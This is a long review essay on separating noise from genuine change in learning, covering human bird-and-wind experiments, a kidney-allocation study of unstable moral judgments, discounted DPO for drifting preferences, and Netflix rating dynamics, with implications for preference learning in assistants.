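In *Computational processes of simultaneous learning of stochasticity and volatility in humans*, Piray and Daw (2024) asked 223 people to catch bags of coins that an invisible bird dropped. Participants placed a bucket where they expected the next bag to land. The bird moved a random distance on every trial (volatility), and wind blew the bags off course (stochasticity, or noise). Participants played four blocks of 50 trials, one for each combination of low or high volatility (4 or 49) and low or high stochasticity (16 or 64).

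The formula for the long-run learning rate gives these ideal values:

| | Light wind | Strong wind |
|---|---|---|
| Calm bird | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Restless bird | 0.79 | 0.57 |

On every trial, the bucket showed what participants expected, so the researchers could measure learning rates directly. People learned faster when the bird was restless and more slowly when the wind was strong (p < 0.001 for both). A second experiment with 420 people gave the same result.

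People adjusted their learning rates in the right direction, but by too little. On average, the ideal rate is 0.38 higher for the restless bird than for the calm one. In the first experiment, the confidence interval for the volatility effect runs from 0.03 to 0.06. Even if the regression was set up so that this effect is only half the difference between the birds, people raised their rate by no more than about 0.12. They generally learned too fast, especially when the bird was calm.

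People's learning rates also rose by about 0.03 on average after two consecutive errors in the same direction, and fell by about the same amount after two in opposite directions. People took longer to respond when the product of the two errors was close to zero, where the evidence favours neither real change nor noise.

These results bear on the dispute about imprecise thinking. A particle filter that estimates both variances fit 88% of participants better than an ordinary Kalman filter. It also fit better than the hierarchical Gaussian filter and a model whose random errors grow with its updates, similar to the one Findling and his co-authors proposed. Such a model would not update more slowly in strong wind, because wind causes large updates just as a restless bird does. People did update more slowly, so imprecision alone can't explain their behaviour in this task. Piray and Daw do not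 rule out that people track something simpler than two separate variances, such as the ratio between them.

### Sorting people by their mistakes

Individuals varied a lot around these averages. In the first bird experiment, almost 30% of people learned faster when the wind was strong, and 35% learned more slowly when the bird was restless, as the damaged versions of the model did. When Piray and Daw sorted people using a fitted Kalman filter instead, only 8% made both mistakes.

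Fang and Piray (2026), in *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, gave the bird task to 2,532 people to study these mistakes more closely. On average, people again learned faster with the restless bird and more slowly in strong wind. The researchers then sorted the participants using two thresholds from the 643 people in the earlier experiments. The volatility threshold was the average amount by which the restless bird had raised the learning rate, and the noise threshold was the average amount by which strong wind had lowered it.

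| Group | With a restless bird, learning rate | In strong wind, learning rate | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Rises by more than the volatility threshold | Falls by more than the noise threshold | 526 |
| Stochasticity-blind | Rises by more than the volatility threshold | Rises by more than the volatility threshold | 349 |
| Volatility-blind | Falls by more than the noise threshold | Falls by more than the noise threshold | 315 |
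| No group | Any other combination | Any other combination | 1,342 |

More than half of the participants therefore belong to no group. Many of them may have adjusted correctly to both the bird and the wind, but by less than the earlier average, so the figures don't mean that a fifth of people are intact and the rest impaired.

They also do not show that there are distinct types of learner. Fang and Piray argue that requiring two criteria ensures the groups reflect reliable differences rather than measurement noise. But a rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that if people's responses to the bird and the wind varied independently, each along a bell curve, the same thresholds would put about 600 people in the intact group and about 300 in each of the others, which is close to the actual numbers. Some of the variation in responses must be measurement error, because each person's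 result depends on only four blocks of trials. Fang and Piray leave to future research whether people would fall into the same group months later.

They were mainly interested in psychiatric symptoms. Stochasticity-blind people reported more anxiety and depression than volatility-blind people, who reported more problems with gambling and other compulsive behaviour. These correlations come from online questionnaires and are weak. Across the whole sample, the anxiety and depression score accounted for about half a percent of the variation in average learning rates, and it was unrelated to how people responded to the wind.

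Smaller studies of anxiety disagree. In *Trait anxiety selectively amplifies reward learning under uncertainty*, Deshmukh and Ramakrishnan (2026) found that the more anxious of 50 participants learned too fast from rewards when the task was stable but noisy. In *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity*, McCoy and Lawson (2025) ran two experiments, with 80 and 160 people, and found a different pattern for anxiety in each. The links don't show that misjudging noise causes anxiety, or the reverse.

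### A study in which people didn't slow down

*Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* (Pulcu and Browning, 2025) found no consistent response to noise. Seventy people chose between two shapes in blocks of 60 trials. Each choice brought both a win and a loss of up to £1, and participants also saw the amounts for the other shape. In volatile blocks, the average amount jumped between a low range and a high one every 9 to 15 trials, and in stable blocks it stayed the same. Individual amounts varied around the average with a standard deviation of 5 or 35 pence. The researchers chose these values so that high volatility and high noise produced a similar range of amounts, and people had to use the order of the outcomes to tell them apart.

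Volatility raised learning rates, as in the earlier experiments, but the increase was clear only when noise was low. Noise had no significant overall effect on learning rates (p = 0.43). In stable blocks, it made people learn faster when they should have learned more slowly (p = 0.031), and in volatile blocks it did not significantly slow learning.

To find out why, Pulcu and Browning built a Bayesian observer, an ideal learner that assigns probabilities to many possible values of volatility and noise. On the same outcomes, it learned faster under volatility and more slowly under noise. Removing its ability to track changes in either one produced the reversals that Piray and Daw had described, but these didn't match people's behavior. The match was better when the researchers impaired the observer more mildly, by reducing the number of values it could distinguish, at minimum to "high" and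 "low". They chose the degree of coarsening separately for each participant, and it was greater for noise than for volatility. The coarsened observer often misclassified high noise as high volatility. Its learning rate still rose with volatility but no longer responded reliably to noise.

The researchers chose the coarsening to match each person's choices, which guaranteed some resemblance, as they acknowledge. They therefore also compared the model with pupil size, which they had not used for the fitting. Participants' pupils were wider when the coarsened observer's estimate of volatility was high or its estimate of noise was low, although pupil size had not followed the actual blocks in this way. The coarsened observer's noise estimates also accounted for some variation in pupil size that the ideal observer's did not, but the evidence for this is modest (p = 0.04). When the researchers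 instead coarsened the observer's estimate of the average amount, the model explained neither the learning rates nor pupil size.

McCoy and Lawson also found that volatility raised learning rates only when noise was low. Their participants chose between two cups, one of which hid a coin more often than the other.

### Why the results may differ

Pulcu and Browning had far fewer participants than the bird experiments, but that does not fully explain their results. In the first bird experiment, the average effect of noise was 0.43 times the standard deviation of that effect between people. An experiment with 70 participants would detect an effect of this size about 94% of the time. Pulcu and Browning's chance of detecting it was probably lower, because choices give a less precise measure of learning rates than bucket positions do. The faster learning in stable, noisy blocks could also have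 occurred by chance in a small sample, but a small sample gives no other reason to expect that result.

Piray and Daw suggest that noise may have different effects when observations are binary. This doesn't fit the published version of Pulcu and Browning's study, where choices were binary but people saw exact amounts of money. Fang and Piray ran a second experiment in which both choices and outcomes were binary. 723 people searched for treasure that a hidden sea lion had left on one side of a beach, and in a companion task they avoided jellyfish that came with a hidden turtle. In both tasks, learning rates rose with volatility and fell with noise. However, the researchers calculated these rates from a fitted model that estimates volatility and noise by Bayes' rule. Such a model will tend to produce the expected pattern whatever people do, so the result is weaker evidence than bucket movements.

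The instructions differed more. Piray and Daw told participants that the bird moved at random and that the wind scattered the bags. They let people practise with a visible bird, tested their understanding, and announced each new combination of bird and wind. Participants had to work out how strong each source of randomness was, but they knew that both existed. Pulcu and Browning told people only that the best option might change, and McCoy and Lawson gave similar advice. Because these participants had heard only about change, they may have mistaken noise for change.

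Foucault, Weber and Hunt (2025) offer a more specific version of this explanation in *Environmental dynamics shape human learning*. They ran the beam-catching experiments described earlier, in which the average direction of the beams either jumped or drifted. For errors of the same size, players moved their paddles less when the beams scattered widely. But wide scatter also produces more large errors, and a learner that expects jumps should react strongly to those. Even a learner that makes no mistakes can therefore have a higher average learning rate when there is more noise.

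On this account, Piray and Daw's participants expected the bird to drift because the instructions described it that way, while Pulcu and Browning's participants were free to expect jumps. The averages in Pulcu and Browning's volatile blocks did jump, typically by about 35 pence. This equals the standard deviation of the high noise, so a single outcome in a noisy but stable block could easily look like a jump.

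The reviewers of Foucault and colleagues' paper found the claims about noise hard to evaluate, partly because the paper gave too little detail about its models. One also pointed out that players often left the paddle where it was after a small error, which counts as a learning rate of zero. Small errors are rarer when the beams scatter widely, so the average rate could rise with noise simply because people don't bother with small corrections.

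Either way, a single average per block can mislead. In *A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning*, Ikwunne, Parham and Pulcu (2025) similarly criticize the standard method because people's learning rates depend on the size of each error. Comparing errors of equal size would be a fairer test of whether people discount noise.

The instructions seem the most likely cause of the disagreement, but none of these studies varied the instructions alone. The two sides also agree more than their main results suggest. In the model that Piray and Daw fitted to their participants, strong wind raised the estimates of both volatility and stochasticity. Even people who knew about the wind seem to have mistaken some of its effect for movement of the bird.

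### Estimating both variances in an assistant

A value learner that estimates only volatility will mistake a noisy user for one whose preferences are changing. Developers could easily build this fault into an assistant, because the volatile Kalman filter and the hierarchical Gaussian filter both assume the noise level is known. *PEARL*, the method for choosing among language models' answers, has a milder version of the problem because it reacts to the size of an error but ignores its direction. Requiring two successive errors in the same direction would remove about half of the false alarms caused by pure noise, but would delay the reaction by one observation.

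Estimating both variances can take little computation. For their binary tasks, Fang and Piray replaced the particle filter with a fixed grid of candidate values, ten each for volatility and stochasticity. Each of the 100 combinations needs only a few lines of arithmetic per observation.

This version suits the comparisons between two answers that developers use to train reward models. Here v is the chance that the user's preference flips between observations, and s is the chance that a choice fails to match the preference. If r is the learner's probability that the user prefers short answers, then just before the next choice that probability becomes

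q = (1 − v) × r + v × (1 − r)

If the user then picks the long answer, Bayes' rule gives

r′ = q × s / (q × s + (1 − q) × (1 − s))

Suppose the learner is 95% sure that the user prefers short answers. With v = 0.01 and s = 0.2, one choice of a long answer lowers that to 80%. With v = 0.2 and s = 0.05, the same choice lowers it to 15%. The learner gives more weight to combinations with high stochasticity if the user then alternates between short and long answers, and to combinations with low stochasticity if the user picks a run of short answers followed by a run of long ones.

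All of these methods assume that noise affects each observation independently, but with real users it often doesn't. The user who asked for three long answers in one week may have had a report due on Friday. All three requests would then be off in the same direction, and a learner that relies on their order would take them as evidence of volatility. None of the experiments included noise that lasted for several trials. In this case, an assistant should give long answers for the week and then return to short ones, but a Kalman filter can't do this because it keeps no record of its earlier estimate.

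Developers can reduce the problem by giving the system other evidence about the cause, as Piray and Daw told their participants about the wind. The number of people who use an account is a direct clue to how noisy its requests will be. An assistant can also ask whether the user wants long answers from now on or only this week.

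## A kidney allocation study of unstable moral judgments

A user who starts asking for long answers usually knows whether the change is permanent. People may be less sure when their answer to a moral question changes. If someone picks one patient to get a kidney when asked on Monday and another when asked on Thursday, their values may have changed, or the choice may have been so close that they could pick either patient on any day.

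In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how often people reverse themselves in this way. The participants are in the position of the user, unlike those in the gambling and bird experiments, and the researchers tried to track their judgments with statistical models.

### Sixty choices a session

In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of hypothetical patients and chose which patient in each pair should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient: child dependents, life years to be gained from a transplant, years on the waiting list, the chance of rejecting the kidney, obesity, expected weekly working hours, drinks per day before diagnosis, and past violent crimes.

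Six of the pairs came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the features and the patients' positions each time so that participants would not recognise the repeats. In two of the repeated pairs, seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other. In two more, two features favoured each patient and the rest were equal. The final two were the hardest, with four features favouring each patient.

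The researchers recruited 1,410 people, but only 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and only 132 completed all five. Sessions took about 22 minutes and were about two days apart, so the study lasted up to two weeks. It can therefore show changes over days in laypeople who were willing to keep coming back.

### Response stability and model stability

Response stability is the share of a person's answers to a repeated pair that match that person's more frequent answer. Someone who sees a pair ten times and chooses patient A eight times has a response stability of 0.8. The lowest possible value is 0.5.

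On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and did so more often when more features conflicted. Someone answering at random six to ten times per pair would depart from their usual answer 34 to 38% of the time on average, so a rate of 20% is more than half of what guessing would produce. The rate for guessing is below 50% because whichever answer comes up more often counts as the usual one.

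Boerstler and colleagues had reported similar figures in 2024, from a study with fewer than 50 people. Participants changed their answers to controversial kidney cases about 10 to 18% of the time, and more often when they found a case difficult or took longer to answer. The larger study found the same two associations. Its range starts lower, probably because it included some easy pairs.

Keswani and colleagues argue from these associations that the instability isn't just random noise. But random noise can also increase with difficulty. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, even a person whose scores for the patients never change picks the lower-scoring patient more often when the scores are close.

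Six pairs reveal only a little about how a person decides, so the researchers also measured model stability. They fitted a separate logistic model to each person's answers in each session. Such a model gives every feature a weight, adds up the weighted differences between the two patients, and turns the total into a probability of choosing patient A. The researchers then applied the models from two sessions to the same 10,000 random pairs of patients and calculated

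model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 85% of the pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.70. Even a person whose preferences never changed would score below 1, because 60 answers give only rough estimates of eight weights.

A person's models tended to agree less the further apart the sessions were, though the correlation was weak (−0.12, p < 0.001). This is some of the study's best evidence that preferences really changed, since constant noise would make models from neighbouring sessions disagree as much as models from distant ones. But unfamiliarity with the task could produce the same pattern. If people answered more erratically in their first session, agreement would fall with time even if nobody's preferences changed, because among five sessions only one of the four neighbouring pairs includes the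 first session, while the pair furthest apart always does. Repeating the analysis without the first session would test this explanation.

### Separating noise from change

The repeated pairs could give a clearer answer. Imagine two participants, a waverer and a convert, who each see the same pair twice in each of five sessions. The waverer chooses patient B once in the second session and once in the fourth, and patient A every other time. The convert chooses patient A throughout the first four sessions and patient B both times in the fifth. Both have a response stability of 0.8. But the waverer twice gave contradictory answers within minutes, which suggests noise, while the convert's answers changed only between sessions, which suggests a change of mind.

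The same reasoning works for averages. Let W be the share of same-session pairs of answers that disagree, D the share that disagree when the answers come from different sessions, and c the chance that the person's true preference differs between two sessions. If the preference is the same in both, the two answers disagree with probability W. If it has reversed, they disagree with probability 1 − W. Therefore

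D = (1 − c) × W + c × (1 − W), which gives c = (D − W) / (1 − 2W)

Someone who answers against their true preference one time in ten has a W of 18%. If D is also 18%, all the instability is noise. If D is 30%, the true preference differs between sessions about 19% of the time.

Keswani and colleagues do not report W and D separately. Response stability pools all of a person's answers to a pair, so the 6 to 20% figure mixes noise and change in unknown proportions. A value learner that treated all of it as change would mistake noise for change, as did the people who moved their buckets further in strong wind.

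Keswani and colleagues have published their data, so anyone could calculate the split. The 404 participants completed about 1,660 sessions, which gives nearly 10,000 same-session pairs of answers. That is enough to estimate an average, but each person contributes at most 30 pairs. With 30 pairs, a W of 18% has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so the method can hardly be used to tell whether a particular person is wavering or has changed their mind.

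Psychologists who study choices between gambles have developed this idea into a full statistical model. In *MARTER*, Birnbaum and Wan (2020) treat reversals within a session as errors, give each question its own error rate, and let true preferences drift from one session to the next. They require researchers to ask each question at least twice per session, because otherwise researchers couldn't tell errors from drift. Birnbaum and Quan (2020), in *Note on Birnbaum and Wan (2020)*, tested what happens when preferences also change during a session. In their simulations, the analysis counted those changes as noise and so overestimated the error rates, but it still estimated how common each set of preferences was with surprising accuracy. In the kidney study, a participant who formed a firm view halfway through the 60 choices would likewise look noisy.

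Longer gaps may bring more change. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026), experts rescored a set of proposals after about three months. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point, more often up than down. The percentages of scores that stayed the same, rose and fell are all multiples of one eighth, so there may have been very few scores. The experts also did not rescore the proposals soon after the first scoring, so we cannot tell how much of the change was noise.

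### Four groups of participants

To look for different kinds of change, Keswani and colleagues divided the participants at the median of each stability measure.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models of each session | People | Use of the eight features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Few at first, fewer later |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | More at first, fewer later |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Many throughout |
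| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Many throughout, with shifting weights |

Dividing at the median makes half the participants "unstable" on each measure, however stable people are in general. The two measures also have a correlation of 0.65, probably because erratic answers lower both. Three quarters of the participants are in the top and bottom rows, so the table mostly sorts people from consistent to inconsistent.

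A person's overall model stability is the sum of the scores for each pair of consecutive sessions. Someone who completed three sessions has two scores and someone who completed five has four, and the paper does not explain how the researchers allowed for this. If they simply added the scores, people who left early would tend to count as unstable.

Over the sessions, people with stable answers came to rely more heavily on their most important feature. The effect was small but appeared both in those with stable models (r = −0.23 between session number and how evenly they used the features) and in those with unstable models (r = −0.19). In the least stable group, the weights shifted a great deal. Keswani and colleagues support this with a correlation of 0.74 between session number and the total shift in weights, but that total adds up squared changes, so it can only rise. The size of the shifts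 is better evidence, though noisy answers would also make them larger.

### Predicting later choices

The researchers next tested how well AI models could predict each person's choices. One was a Bradley–Terry model in which a small neural network calculates each patient's score. They trained it on 80% of a person's answers and tested it on the rest. It made 16 more wrong predictions per 100 choices in the least stable group than in the most stable one. Some gap was inevitable, because no model can predict a random answer and the researchers had used the same answers to sort people into groups.

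They also fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on answers pooled from all participants. The gap between the most and least stable groups shrank to 0.05, but only because GPT-2 predicted the stable people's answers badly. It made more errors than the individual models in every group.

To see whether predictions go out of date, the researchers trained the neural Bradley–Terry model on one session and tested it on the later ones. In three of four settings, the error rate for the least stable group grew significantly with the number of choices made since training. The exception was the model trained on the second session (p = 0.06).

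The error rate grew only modestly, however. According to the regression in the paper's appendix, a model trained on the first session is wrong about 27% of the time in the least stable group ten choices later, and about 31% of the time after 240 choices. In the most stable group, the error rate rises from about 15% to 17%. Most of the gap between the groups is therefore present within ten choices, before preferences have had much time to drift. Even the later increase might not come from drift, because predictions would also get worse if people kept the same preferences but answered more carelessly.

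A low learning rate looks like the better starting point for an assistant that learned from these participants, because over a week or so there is much stronger evidence of noise in their judgments than of change in their preferences.

### Tired, or decided?

Even if someone calculated W and D and found that many preferences really had changed between sessions, that would not show whether an AI system that helps allocate kidneys should follow the changes. Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate changes, such as those caused by reflection, from morally arbitrary ones, such as those caused by fatigue or wandering attention.

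Whether the system should update for the people who came to use fewer features depends on why they did so. They may have been tired and concentrated on one or two features to save effort, in which case the system should keep the judgments they made when they were weighing everything. Or they may have made up their minds. People often work out what they think while choosing, and may begin with a complicated rule and simplify it as they gain experience. The later choices would then express their considered view, and the system should update.

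Comparing participants' answers at the start of each session with those at the end of the previous one would identify some of the tired participants. Tiredness should build up over a 22-minute session and wear off before the next, while a settled view should carry over. But boredom with the whole study would also carry over, so this comparison couldn't distinguish a bored participant from one who had reached a decision.

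Even a complete record of choices would not show which causes of change ought to count. Few people would want fatigue to determine who gets a kidney. But a participant who stops caring about patients' past crimes after 200 cases may have become fairer or merely numb, and people who agree on the facts could disagree about which.

### Which judgment should the system follow?

One option is to keep the earlier judgment. This protects the system against errors from a person's fatigue or boredom, and it suits someone who studied every feature at first and later stopped bothering. But people also give their first answers before they have thought much about the problem. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that aligning a system with a snapshot of changing preferences may misrepresent a person's longer-term commitments, and this applies to old snapshots as well as new ones.

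Following people's later judgments takes into account what they have learned, and developers can do this simply by giving recent choices more weight. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) describes research in which immediate judgments tend to rest on obvious cues, such as how fluent a text is, while reflective ones can take outcomes and long-term goals into account. But later judgments are not always more reflective. The kidney participants never found out what happened to a patient, so by the fifth session they had more practice but no new information. There is therefore less reason to trust their later answers than those of a doctor who had followed real patients.

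A mixture works well when the differences are noise, because averaging cancels out random errors, but it works less well when the person's principles have really changed. For example, someone might once have given a kidney to whoever had waited longest, but now give it to whoever would gain the most years of life. Ana has waited 11 years and would gain 5, Ben has waited 3 and would gain 15, and Carla has waited 9 and would gain 12. The old principle favours Ana and the new one favours Ben, but a model that gives a year of waiting and a year of life equal weight chooses Carla. She may be a sensible compromise, but the person never held a view that would have picked her.

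The system could also discount people who keep contradicting themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that survey respondents often answer questions they have no opinion on, and recommend excluding or downweighting such answers. This makes sense when there is no preference to learn, but it can change the result considerably. In data where people judged whether AI responses were harmful, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In the kidney study, it would exclude or downweight many of the people who weighed the most features, some of whom may have been inconsistent because they took every case seriously.

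### Asking for reasons

Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show why people changed their decisions, so researchers also need to collect their reasons. In an earlier interview study, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people to explain their kidney decisions for two pairs of patients on which Boerstler's participants had often reversed their choices. Four of the 20 changed their opinions during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgments.

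Many participants could say why they had ignored a feature. Most thought working hours were medically irrelevant, or that tying a transplant to productivity was unfair. Others dismissed differences that seemed too small to matter. Several took waiting time seriously only once it reached five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live 5 to 10 years on average. Without that explanation, someone fitting a model that gives every year of waiting the same weight could mistake a consistent rule for noise.

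A participant's reason can also show whether they have a settled view ("Working hours shouldn't count") or are tired ("I couldn't keep track of everything"). Samkari and Eskridge (2026), in *From Recommendation to Reflection*, propose a decision aid that draws a similar distinction. When a user's choices in a simulated wildfire contradict each other, the aid tries to clarify whether the user's values have changed or the situation called for a different answer. They present its benefits as a hypothesis.

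The main objection is that people may not know why they chose as they did. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* reports that giving AI models the experts' stated criteria did not always improve the match with the experts' scores, possibly because some of those criteria were after-the-fact rationalizations. In the larger kidney study, participants rated after their fifth session how much each feature had influenced them. These ratings matched choices least well among people with stable answers, who had used only a few features but said that more of them mattered. They may have cared about the other features but been too tired to weigh them, or they may have been wrong about how they decide. The finding is fragile because it only just reached significance (p = 0.05) and the groups did not differ when participants ranked the features instead.

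Reasons are still useful if a system treats them as evidence rather than instructions. Suppose it considers fatigue and a settled view equally likely. If 80% of people with a settled view would say that the dropped feature is irrelevant, and 40% of tired people would say the same to justify themselves, then hearing this reason raises the probability of a settled view from 50% to 67%. That justifies a somewhat higher learning rate, but not discarding the earlier judgments.

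The system can then test the person's stated reason on new cases. If someone says that working hours shouldn't count, the system can start a session, while the person is fresh, with two patients who differ greatly in working hours and only slightly in everything else. Someone who still cares about working hours but ignored them because they were tired will probably go back to using them. If the person continues to ignore them, the system has better grounds for updating.

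## Fine-tuning a language model on dated preferences

Keswani and colleagues followed individuals for up to two weeks, but the comparisons that developers use to train chatbots come from many people and can span months or years. Developers usually pool them as if everyone had answered on the same day. In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) instead proposed attaching a date to each comparison and giving old ones less weight.

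### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a popular shortcut for RLHF that needs no separate reward model, because it calculates the score of an answer from the language model itself:

score = τ × ln(probability of the answer under the new model / probability under the reference model)

The reference model is a frozen copy from before this stage of training, and τ is a constant. An answer has a positive score if training has made it more likely. The two scores go into the Bradley–Terry formula, and each comparison adds the usual penalty for giving the person's choice a low probability. Suppose τ is 0.1 and training has made the preferred answer ten times as likely as before and the rejected one a tenth as likely. The gap between their scores is then 0.46, the formula gives the person's choice a probability of 61%, and the penalty has fallen from 0.69 to 0.49.

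Son and colleagues call their version non-stationary DPO. It multiplies each penalty by a discount factor, γ, raised to the age of the comparison:

loss = sum over all comparisons of γ^(T − t − 1) × penalty

Here T is the present time step and t is the step at which the person made the choice. Comparisons from the latest step have full weight. With a γ of 0.95, a comparison's weight halves every 13.5 steps, and with a γ of 1 the method is ordinary DPO.

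When people's preference between two kinds of answer reverses, the old and new labels contradict each other, and the model will tend to follow whichever set has more weight. If each time step has the same number of comparisons, the new labels outweigh the old ones once more than one half-life has passed since the change. Under ordinary DPO, the new labels have to outnumber the old ones, which takes another two years if preferences were stable for two years before the change.

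### The variation budget

To choose γ, Son and colleagues assume an upper limit on how far preferences have moved. They describe people's preferences at each step by a list of d numbers, one for each feature of an answer. The variation budget, B, limits the total distance this list can travel over T steps. A preference that moves one unit and then moves back has used up two units. Their formula for the discount factor is

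γ = 1 − √(B / (d × T))

B / T is the average drift per step, so quadrupling the drift doubles the gap between γ and 1, which roughly halves the half-life.

The first experiment used artificial data with eight preference numbers and 100 steps of 20 comparisons each. For the first 33 steps, the list stayed at 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Over the next 33, the ones fell gradually to 0 while the zeros rose to 1, and the numbers stayed fixed for the last 34. Each of the four pairs of numbers traces a quarter of a circle with a radius of 1, so the whole list moves a distance of √4 × π/2, or about 3.14. The formula gives a discount factor of 1 − √(3.14 / 800), which is about 0.94, and a half-life of about 11 steps. The last 34 steps have 89% of the total weight, compared with 34% under ordinary DPO.

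The experiment hardly tests this formula, because almost any discount worked. Accuracy on new comparisons stayed above 80% for every factor from 0.5 to 0.97 (half-lives of 1 to 23 steps). Above 0.97, the results approached those of ordinary DPO. One would expect the method to fail at about this point, since at 0.98 the half-life exceeds the 34 steps for which the new preferences had been in place. With low factors, the model needed more rounds of training to reach the same accuracy.

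Son and colleagues compared discounting with a sliding window, which gives full weight to the last w steps and none to anything older. A window of 33 steps, which covers almost exactly the period since preferences settled, worked best. Longer windows included contradictory labels and did worse, while a window of 10 steps reached similar accuracy more slowly. Even the best window needed more training than discounting. Windows are therefore more sensitive than discounting to a wrong setting, at least in this example.

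The formula for γ ignores when the drift happens and how many comparisons each step provides, though both ought to matter. If the preferences in the experiment had jumped to their new values at step 95, the budget would have been 2.83 and the factor still 0.94, but five steps later, labels from before the jump would have had almost three quarters of the weight. A developer who collects 20,000 comparisons a day can safely discount old labels faster than one who collects 20.

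Most importantly, it has no term for noise. The Bradley–Terry formula allows for some randomness when scores are close, but γ stays the same when raters make more mistakes. The formula shares this weakness with the learners that estimate volatility but not stochasticity.

A developer also has to know B before using it. Son and colleagues treat B as a known constant, which is common in theoretical work on drifting rewards. They knew B in the artificial example because they created the drift themselves. For a real language model, nobody can directly measure how far the public's preferences have moved in a space with thousands of dimensions.

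Their main theorem puts an upper bound on the regret, which is how much worse the trained model's answers are than the best possible model's, judged by today's preferences. Ignoring logarithms, the bound is proportional to d times the square root of B, divided by the fourth root of the number of comparisons. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for standard methods when preferences don't change. If preferences drift by the same amount at every step, B grows along with the data and the bound stops shrinking, just as the Kalman filter's uncertainty has a floor. The proof covers models that score answers with a weighted sum of fixed features, but not the fine-tuning of a whole neural network.

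### Simulated drift in Llama 2

Son and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 2, a language model with seven billion parameters. They had no record of real people changing their minds, so they created preference drift in three datasets.

In the first, two existing reward models took the place of people. One labelled the comparisons before a change point and the other labelled the rest. The researchers varied the date of the change and the share of comparisons on which the two reward models disagreed, from 50% to 100%. With a discount factor of 0.95, the new labels have the following weight:

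| Change at step | Share of comparisons with new labels | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 93% |
| 66 | 35% | 84% |
| 81 | 20% | 65% |

When the change came late and most labels had reversed, ordinary DPO learned the old preferences, which still made up most of its data. The discounted version stayed above 50% accuracy, the level expected from guessing. When no more than 70% of labels had reversed, the two methods did about equally well.

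The second dataset used survey answers from different countries. Its preferences shifted gradually from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. Discounting reached accuracies above 60%, while the methods without it reached about 55%. Adding the date to each prompt so that the model could learn the trend made no meaningful difference. The researchers kept only answers on which the two countries differed by at least 20 percentage points, so the drift was larger than a random set of questions would have produced.

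In the third dataset, the labels switched from favouring helpful answers to favouring safe ones. The advantage of discounting grew as the change moved closer to the present. Across this dataset and the first, it reached about 20 percentage points. When the switch was gradual, the advantage was over 10 points. (As printed, the paper's formula for the gradual switch runs backwards, which is presumably a misprint.)

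For this dataset, the researchers calculated the discount factor from the date of the change:

γ = 1 − ln(100) / (100 − date of change)

For a change at step 81, the formula gives a discount factor of 0.76 and a half-life of 2.5 steps, so all data from before the change has a weight of less than 1%. Someone who knows the date of a change hardly needs a discount factor, because they could delete the older data. The large gaps on this dataset show what discounting can achieve with the right setting, but a developer who doesn't know the date would have to find that setting some other way.

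Son and colleagues also tested the method on data without drift, where it matched ordinary DPO. They conclude that the method is safe to use when developers don't know whether preferences have changed. But discounting always loses information. At a factor of 0.95, 10,000 comparisons spread over 100 steps provide only as much information as about 3,850 equally weighted ones. This loss may not have affected Llama 2 because its labels came from a reward model, which labels consistently, so a few thousand can be enough. Human labels are noisier, so losing 60% of them would probably hurt more.

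The finished model also stays fixed until developers train it again. If they train it once a year with a half-life of two weeks, users will spend the year with a model that mostly reflects what people happened to want in the month before training.

### Discounting on real Netflix ratings

None of these experiments included preferences that people had changed on their own. *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (Koren, 2009) tested discounting on data that did. About half a million Netflix customers had given more than 100 million dated one-to-five-star ratings to 17,770 films between 1999 and 2005. Each customer's test ratings came after their training ratings, so a method that kept up with changing tastes should have had an advantage.

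Koren tried a range of exponential discounts on two types of recommender system. Predictions improved as the discount became weaker and were best with no discount. Other parts of the study show that tastes did drift, but many old preferences persisted, and old ratings also provided evidence about the films themselves. If thousands of customers loved the same two films in 2001, those films probably appeal to the same kind of person, even if some of the customers have since moved to other genres. Discounting the old ratings weakens that evidence along with the evidence about each customer's taste.

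Koren's alternative gives every rating equal weight in training and lets the model itself change over time. One part of it describes how generously a customer rates films on day t:

generosity = b + α × dev(t) + b_t

The first term is the customer's lasting tendency. The second is a gradual drift that depends on dev(t), which is the number of days between t and the customer's average rating date, raised to the power 0.4. It is negative for days before that average date. A gap of 32 days counts as 4 and a gap of 1,024 days as 16. The third term is a separate adjustment for each day on which the customer rated anything. The system learns all three from the data. It also lets each film's popularity change about every ten weeks.

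The table gives the typical error in stars (root mean squared error) as Koren let more of these things change. These versions of his model ignore which kinds of film a customer likes.

| What can change over time | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9799 |
| Films' popularity | 0.9771 |
| Films' popularity and customers' gradual drift | 0.9731 |
| All of these and single-day effects | 0.9605 |

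Modeling single-day effects reduced the error about three times as much as modeling gradual drift did. Koren suggests that these effects reflect a customer's mood, the influence of one rating on the next, or another member of the household using the account. This kind of noise misleads a Kalman filter because all of a day's ratings are off in the same direction. A model with a separate term for the day can attribute the deviation to that day and leave its estimate of the customer's lasting tendency almost unchanged. An assistant could treat the week of long answers before a deadline the same way.

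Koren then gave each customer's tastes the same three parts. With 200 hidden features for each film and customer, this reduced the error of the best earlier version from 0.8911 to 0.8799. The drop is more meaningful than it looks because errors on this dataset fell within a narrow range, and Netflix's own system had an error of 0.9514. According to the abstract of the later journal version of *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, these methods played a significant role in the solution that won Netflix's public contest.

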